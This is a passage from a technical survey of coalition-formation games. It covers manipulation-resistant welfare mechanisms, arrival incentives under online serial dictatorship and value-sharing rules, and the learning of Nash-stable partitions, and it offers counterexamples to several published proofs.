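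- If the mechanism keeps them apart, the second agent can guarantee that she will be alone by reporting −1. If her true value is −0.5, this raises her worst case from −0.5 to 0.

With two agents, every welfare-maximizing mechanism has an obvious manipulation. This contradicts the claim by Ferraioli and colleagues that a suitable tie-breaking rule always avoids obvious manipulations. Their proof rescales the liar's report to keep all values within the limits, but that report has to stay fixed. The proof therefore doesn't settle the question for larger groups either.

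When agents choose from a short list of values, the result depends on how much a dislike counts. Ferraioli and colleagues study the values 1 for a like, 0 for indifference and −x for a dislike. For 20 agents, their thresholds are as follows:

| Size of a dislike, x | Can a welfare-maximizing mechanism avoid obvious manipulation? |
|---|---|
| 37 or more | yes |
| between 1 and 37 | no |
| from 1/21 to 1 | yes |
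| from about 1/26 to 1/21 | unknown |
| from 1/199 to about 1/26 | no |
| 1/199 or less | yes, and it can even be strategyproof |

Each "yes" requires a suitable tie-breaking rule. If dislikes are very small, the weakly connected components maximize welfare, and agents gain nothing by lying, for the same reason as under appreciation of friends. If dislikes are very large, the mechanism can always keep an agent away from everyone she dislikes, so she is never worse off than she would be alone.

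Aversion to enemies falls between these cases. Suppose ten agents all consider one another friends, except that agent 1 has one enemy. A friend is worth 1 and an enemy −10. If agent 1 joins the other nine, she gets 8 − 10 = −2 and they gain 9 in total. Welfare rises by 7, so the optimum puts all ten together. If she instead reports that everyone is her enemy, any companion would lower reported welfare, so she is alone and gets 0 whatever the others report. Lying therefore improves her worst case, and the manager can't prevent this by breaking ties differently because the optimum has no ties here.

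Flammini, Fomenko and Varricchio (2025) show in *Non-obvious Manipulability in Hedonic Games with Friends Appreciation Preferences* that, under these preferences, some welfare-maximizing mechanism is not obviously manipulable. Computing its partition is NP-hard. Their polynomial-time mechanism guarantees almost 1/4 of the optimal welfare, but the randomized mechanism already achieves this on average and is fully strategyproof. Relaxing strategyproofness to non-obvious manipulability therefore gains much less in this class than for unrestricted values.

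### Can a manager rely on agents to miss the other lies?

Ferraioli and colleagues argue that strategyproofness protects against agents who are cleverer than real people. If 20 agents each report a value of −1, 0 or 1 for every other agent, 19 of them can report in about 10^172 ways, and the remaining agent can't check a lie against all of them. Comparing only the best and worst cases is much easier. Ferraioli and colleagues cite experiments in which people reason poorly about hypothetical cases, and evidence from school choice that participants overlook profitable lies.

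But an agent can find a good lie without examining every case. Suppose that two agents face a welfare-maximizing mechanism, values can be any numbers, and agent 2 values agent 1 at −1. If she reports −10, she avoids agent 1 whenever agent 1's report is between 1 and 10. Otherwise, the result is the same as if she had been honest. The lie can help her and can't hurt her, and "exaggerate your dislikes" is easy advice to follow. The only reason it doesn't count as an obvious manipulation is that agent 1 might report 11, in which case she still ends up with agent 1, so her worst case is unchanged.

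Another weak requirement, risk-averse truthfulness, assumes that agents lie only if the lie sometimes helps and never hurts. Ferraioli and colleagues use the same kind of lie to show that no mechanism meeting this requirement can secure a positive fraction of the optimum, whether values can be any numbers or only those between −1 and 1. The mechanisms that achieve the full optimum therefore assume that agents overlook even lies that carry no risk.

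The definition also depends on details that have little to do with how hard a lie is to spot. For example, capping the values that agents may enter can make a lie count as obvious, even though the agent has the same reasons to exaggerate as before.

If agents lie, the welfare guarantee no longer applies to their true preferences, because the mechanism maximizes welfare according to the reports. In the four-agent example, b's lie reduces true welfare to a sixth of the optimum. Lies are most likely when agents know roughly what the others will report, or when the same people repeat the process and can learn from the results. The weaker requirement is easier to defend for a single round among strangers.

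The case for it also depends on the alternatives. When agents report only likes, dislikes or indifference, or when their preferences follow appreciation of friends, a manager who accepts random choices can use a mechanism that is fully strategyproof, guarantees some welfare and runs in polynomial time. If agents may report any numbers, positive or negative, no strategyproof mechanism guarantees any welfare, so the manager has to give up either the welfare guarantee or the protection against subtler lies.

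## What happens when agents who arrive or learn over time also act in their own interest?

In the previous section's mechanisms, all agents report their values at once. When agents arrive one at a time, they may also gain by choosing when to arrive. Some agents may not know their own values until they have worked with the others.

### Lies and delays under online serial dictatorship

Bullinger and Romen use online serial dictatorship to keep a partition Pareto-optimal. The first member of each coalition leads it, and a newcomer joins the most senior leader who likes her. Suppose agents report their own values and may lie.

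Only leaders' reports matter, and an agent can't become a leader by changing her report, because that depends on what earlier leaders report about her. A leader chooses among the newcomers whom all more senior leaders have rejected. Her report doesn't affect which newcomers these are, and how much she values each one doesn't depend on whom else she accepts. She therefore does best by accepting exactly those she likes, so the rule is strategyproof. Strict preferences are needed only for Pareto optimality.

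An agent also doesn't benefit from letting some others arrive first, assuming the order of the others stays the same and everyone is honest.

- If a leader would have taken i on time, the same leader takes her later, because any leader who appears in the meantime is more junior. An agent who leads nobody has no influence on where others go, so the final partition is the same.
- If no leader would have taken i, she would have led a coalition herself. She could then have chosen among all later arrivals whom the leaders before her turn away. If she waits, she may still lead, or she may join a leader who arrived in the meantime. Either way, all her companions come from that same pool. By arriving on time she gets everyone in the pool whom she likes and nobody whom she dislikes, so waiting can't be better.

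Combining a delay with a lie gains nothing more, since honesty is best at every position.

Arriving earlier can help an agent a great deal. In the four-agent example, ab = 1, ac = ad = 3, bc = bd = −3 and cd = 0. If the agents arrive in the order a, b, c, d, agent a accepts everybody because she likes them all, and b ends up with 1 − 3 − 3 = −5. If b arrives first, she accepts a, rejects c and d, and gets 1.

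Under greedy placement, by contrast, an agent can gain by waiting. If the agents arrive in the order a, b, c, d, greedy placement pairs a with b, and a gets a utility of 1. If a waits until b and c have arrived and been placed in separate coalitions, a joins c, d then joins them, and a gets a utility of 6.

Serial dictatorship gives agents good incentives but reduces welfare. The maximum total welfare in this game is 12, but serial dictatorship achieves only 2 if a or b arrives first and 6 if c or d does. Its average over random orders is therefore 4, compared with 25/3 for greedy placement.

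Agent b has no reason to object when she arrives, because being with a is worth 1 to her. Agents c and d make her worse off when they join later. If every member could veto newcomers, b would keep them out, but then a would have a reason to lie. If a reported honestly, she would end up with only b and get a utility of 1. If a claimed to dislike b, she would get c and d instead, for a utility of 6.

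### When a coalition earns money

In the coalition of all four agents, a gets 7 and b gets −5, and a cannot compensate b because the game does not allow payments. If agent 1 values agent 2 at 100 and agent 2 values agent 1 at −1, they cannot stay together in a stable partition without payments. With a payment of 2 from agent 1 to agent 2, both would be better off together than apart.

*Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games* (Aziz, Guo and Sun, 2025) studies a single coalition that grows over time, such as a startup. Each arrival raises the coalition's value or leaves it unchanged. The planner must immediately distribute any increase among the players present and cannot take it back. Everyone knows the values, so nobody can lie about them, but players can delay their arrival.

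Paying each newcomer the value she adds encourages delay. If a product needs two founders, the first to arrive gets nothing and the second gets everything, so each waits for the other. *Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games* (Ge, Zhang and Zhao) gives an example showing that equal shares can have the same problem. A product is worth 1 and needs A, B and either C or D. A player is critical if the others present could not make the product without her. C and A arrive first, and B can either come next or wait until D has arrived.

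| Who gets paid | B comes before D | B waits for D |
|---|---|---|
| the newcomer | B gets 1 | B gets 1 |
| the first critical player | C gets 1 | A gets 1 |
| all critical players equally | A, B and C get 1/3 each | A and B get 1/2 each |
| Egalitarian Value-Sharing | A, B and C get 1/3 each | A gets 2/3, B gets 1/3 |
| a smallest sufficient team, equally | A, B and C get 1/3 each | A, B and C get 1/3 each |

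When critical players receive equal shares, B gains by waiting because D's arrival makes C replaceable. Ge and colleagues propose Egalitarian Value-Sharing, which removes this gain by paying B as if she had arrived as soon as she could have completed the product, and giving the rest to the other critical players. Paying only the first critical player also removes the gain, but B then gets nothing for work that nobody else can do.

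The rule in the last row comes from Aziz and colleagues. It goes through the players from the last to arrive to the first, drops each one the others don't need, and pays those who remain. When B arrives last, the rule drops D and keeps C.

Ge and colleagues also want each player's average share over all arrival orders to equal her Shapley value, the average amount she adds to the coalition's value. This is not always possible if shares must never fall and nobody can gain by waiting. Suppose a product needs A and either B or C.

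1. A adds the full value of 1 in four of the six orders, so her Shapley value is 2/3.
2. In the four orders where A is not last, the first two players complete the product and their shares are then final. Fairness in the game with only those two players gives A an average of 1/2.
3. For her overall average to be 2/3, A must get the full 1 whenever she comes last.
4. But then she must also get 1 whenever she comes earlier, or she would wait. This contradicts step 2.

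Aziz and colleagues replace this kind of fairness with four other requirements: nobody gains by delaying, a newcomer who adds value receives a share at once, every critical player already present receives part of each increase, and a player who adds nothing to any group of those present has received nothing. Giving equal shares to everyone who contributes to some group meets all four requirements, but finding out who contributes can require looking up the values of exponentially many coalitions. Aziz and colleagues prove that every equal-sharing rule with these properties has this problem. A rule with unequal shares can avoid it. If the rule gives the shares to the team from the last row of the table, and never gives a later member more than an earlier one, it can meet all four requirements with a number of lookups proportional to n².

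None of these rules can also guarantee every player what she could earn alone. Suppose two people earn 1 each whether or not they work together. The second adds exactly what she could earn alone, so guaranteeing her that amount leaves none of it for the first, even though the first is critical.

### When newcomers choose their coalition

In the model of Zhang and colleagues, newcomers choose their own coalitions, each picking the option that pays her most at that moment, and the planner controls only the sharing rule. A coalition's value never falls when someone joins. If the planner cannot revise payments, the sharing rule can guarantee at most 3/m of the optimum, where m is, as before, the ratio between the highest and lowest values a coalition can have.

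Zhang and colleagues come close to this limit with a rule that pays for contributions above a threshold, which secures the smaller of 1/2 and 3/m. A much cruder rule does nearly as well. If the planner pays newcomers nothing for joining an existing coalition, everyone stays alone. Any coalition of two or more in the optimum is worth at most m times the minimum, while its members alone earn at least twice the minimum, so the rule secures 2/m, which is more than 1/2 when m is below 4.

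Revisable payments can help when few players arrive. If n players arrive and n < m − 1, the best guarantee is between 2/n and 3/n of the optimum. With m = 100 and n = 20, that is between 10% and 15%, while the guarantee with final payments is at most 3%.

Unlike the guarantees for sums of fixed values, the guarantee of 3/m does not shrink as more agents arrive. This is partly because every coalition in this model has a positive value and none can be worth more than the maximum. Payments also let the planner steer newcomers. Suppose a coalition in the four-agent example earns its members' total utility, and the planner pays a newcomer for the value she adds only if it is more than 2. If the agents arrive in the order a, b, c, d, then b would add exactly 2 by joining a and would be paid nothing, so she has no reason to join. If she stays alone, c and d each add 6 when they arrive, get paid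 for it, and complete the optimal partition. With fixed values, b would join a because she would gain 1 that no one could withhold.

But the right threshold depends on the game. If nobody came after b, the planner would have given up the only welfare available. Payments let the planner decide how to respond to uncertainty about later arrivals, but they don't remove it.

### A manager who learns the values

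New students who form study groups don't yet know whom they work well with. In *Online Learning of Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, Cohen and Agmon first consider a manager who forms the groups. In each round, some of the agents show up, and the manager partitions them before their values for that round become known. The manager's regret is the welfare lost over T rounds compared with the best single partition in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round tends to 0.

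If groups have a maximum size, no polynomial-time method can keep the manager's total within a constant factor of the best fixed partition's total, under standard complexity assumptions. Cohen and Agmon therefore drop the size limit and let agents split their time between groups. They state that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the split in the direction that reduces the latest loss, has regret of order √T.

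A two-agent example refutes this. Suppose there are two groups, and the agents dislike each other by 1 in every round. The algorithm starts by splitting each agent's time equally between the groups. Under the cost that Cohen and Agmon define, an agent with any time in a group suffers from each other member in proportion to that member's time there. Each agent therefore loses 1 per round, and small changes to the split don't change this loss, so the algorithm never adjusts the split. Keeping the agents apart would reduce the loss to zero, so regret over T rounds is 2T. The proof wrongly assumes that the cost is convex. Convexity would prevent the algorithm from getting stuck in this way.

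Cohen and Agmon also turn time shares into partitions by placing each agent in a group with a probability equal to her share. Their bound for this method compares the manager with the best partition of each round, but it includes a term that can grow in proportion to T. The term does grow this way in the example with two agents, where the method puts them together half of the time.

### Selfish agents who share what they learn

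*Online Learning of Coalition Structures by Selfish Agents* (Cohen and Agmon, 2025) studies a second model, which has no manager. In each of T rounds, every agent picks one of n rooms, and the agents in the same room form a coalition. When two agents meet, each gets the same value from the other. This value varies randomly around a fixed average for each pair, between −1 and 1. The agents don't know these averages at first.

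Under semi-bandit feedback, an agent sees how much utility she got from each companion, while under bandit feedback she sees only the total. In both cases, all agents post what they observed on a shared platform.

Nash regret measures how far the agents are from Nash stability over T rounds. The gap in each round is the most that any agent could have gained on average by choosing her room differently while the others kept to their choices, and Nash regret is the sum of these gaps. If it grows more slowly than T, some round must come close to Nash stability.

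Under semi-bandit feedback, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the value of each pair by its average so far, and add a bonus that shrinks as the two meet more often.
2. Treat these estimates as the true values. Starting from any partition, simulate moves by single agents until nobody can gain more than a small ε.
3. Send everyone to the resulting rooms and record the new feedback.

The bonus makes the agents try unfamiliar companions. If a companion turns out to be good, the agents have found a better partition, and if not, their estimate of its value falls.

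The estimated game is symmetric, so each simulated move in step 2 raises the total weight inside coalitions by more than ε, and the moves must end. By the counting argument used for whole-number values, a game with known values between −1 and 1 allows at most n(n−1)/ε such moves. An approximately Nash-stable partition is therefore easy to find, unlike an exactly stable one.

Cohen and Agmon prove that under semi-bandit feedback, Nash regret is at most of order √(n³T), up to a logarithmic factor. The dependence on T is essentially the best possible, but for 20 agents and 95% confidence, the bound on the average gap falls below 1 only after about 170,000 rounds, even if we ignore its constant factor. That is a lenient target, since a single companion is worth at most 1 on average. The bound therefore guarantees little for students who meet once a week, though real groups may learn faster than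 it suggests.

Cohen and Agmon give a bound of order n³√T for bandit feedback, again apart from a logarithmic factor. Each agent keeps an average and a bonus for every coalition she has been in, and they claim that the simulated moves still end. But two agents may have different bonuses for being alone. Suppose that three agents have had totals of 0 in every round so far. Agent 1 has been alone nine times, agents 1 and 2 have been a pair four times, and agent 2 has been alone once. Each agent prefers the coalition she has been in less often, so agent 1 prefers the pair to being alone, while agent 2 prefers being alone to the pair. If agent 3 stays in a room of her own, agent 2 can keep moving away and agent 1 can keep following her forever. The estimated game therefore has no potential, and the proof that the moves end does not cover bandit feedback.

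The agents in this model act selfishly only in choosing which group to join. They follow the algorithm's optimistic estimates even when a familiar group would be safer, and they report their feedback honestly. Under semi-bandit feedback, the platform could at least check these reports, because both members of a pair see the same value. It could not check them directly if agents reported only totals.

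### Learning without a shared platform

In *Decentralized Online Learning by Selfish Agents in Coalition Formation*, Cohen and Agmon remove the platform. Each agent knows only whom she has met and her own totals. In each round, she uses her latest total to shift some probability towards the room that currently looks best, a technique called the Frank-Wolfe method. Cohen and Agmon state that the resulting Nash regret is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

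But agents can have low Nash regret without having learned anything. As Cohen and Agmon point out, if everyone picks a room uniformly at random, all rooms are equally good on average, so nobody can gain by choosing differently and Nash regret is exactly 0 from the first round. In the four-agent example with four rooms, any two agents meet with probability 1/4, so the expected welfare is 0.5 out of a possible 12.

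Cohen and Agmon want agents to learn strategies that reflect their preferences, but Nash regret does not measure this when agents may choose at random. The shared-platform algorithm avoids the problem because its simulated moves produce a definite partition. A small gap then means that each agent is almost as well off in her current coalition as she would be in any other.

### Learning from records

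A consulting firm may not want to try out bad teams just to learn from them, but it may have records of past projects. Cohen (2026), in *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions*, asks when such records are enough to find a Nash-stable outcome. The model is broader than the one used so far because agents may join several coalitions at once and the value of a pair may depend on the coalition.

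When the records show what each agent got from each companion, Cohen's condition requires that, for some Nash-stable outcome, they include every size that each group could have after a single agent changes her choice. If one of these sizes is missing, there are games in which no algorithm can guarantee a gap below 1/2, however many records it has.

The proof uses six agents, two rooms and values that depend on group size. In the first game, each companion in room 1 is worth 1, except in a group of three, where each is worth −1. In the second game, the exception is a group of six. Anyone with company in room 2 gets −1/2 in both games. The records include room 1 only with two, four or five agents, and both games assign the same values at those sizes. The only stable partitions in the second game put five agents in room 1, but these are unstable in the first game because the sixth agent would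 gain 5 by joining them.

Cohen also claims that covering the sizes is sufficient, even for finding a definite partition, but this cannot be right when values differ between pairs. Suppose there are four agents and four rooms, and all pairs except 1 and 2 have a value of −1. The records show groups of up to three in every room, but never 1 and 2 together. In a stable partition, 1 and 2 must be together if they value each other at 1 and apart if they value each other at −1. The records satisfy Cohen's condition but are consistent with both cases, so the firm can't use them to determine which partition is stable. Picking rooms at random is stable either way, but it doesn't require any records. To find a stable partition in an ordinary additively separable game, the firm needs to know who worked well with whom, not just the group sizes.

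Records of each agent's total value are even less informative. Suppose all four agents always worked together and each got a total of −0.5. The value might be 1 for the pairs {1,2} and {3,4}, −1 for {1,3} and {2,4}, and −0.5 for the other two. The totals would be the same if the values 1 and −1 were swapped, but the only stable partition would change from {1,2}, {3,4} to {1,3}, {2,4}. If values don't vary, a single round of feedback about each companion would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

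Cohen proves that with totals alone, covering all the relevant sizes is not enough. In a construction with three agents who may join two coalitions at once, no algorithm can guarantee a gap below 1/20. A stricter condition is sufficient, namely that the records contain at least as much information about an agent's values as a large sample of the outcomes she could bring about by changing only her own choice, starting from some Nash-stable outcome. Ridge regression can then estimate the value of each pair from many different totals. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of records, apart from logarithmic factors and the error in the final optimization.

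In simulations with 5 to 25 agents and up to 30,000 records, Cohen's algorithm came close to Nash stability when the recorded agents had chosen their coalitions at random. It failed when only one agent had varied her choices.
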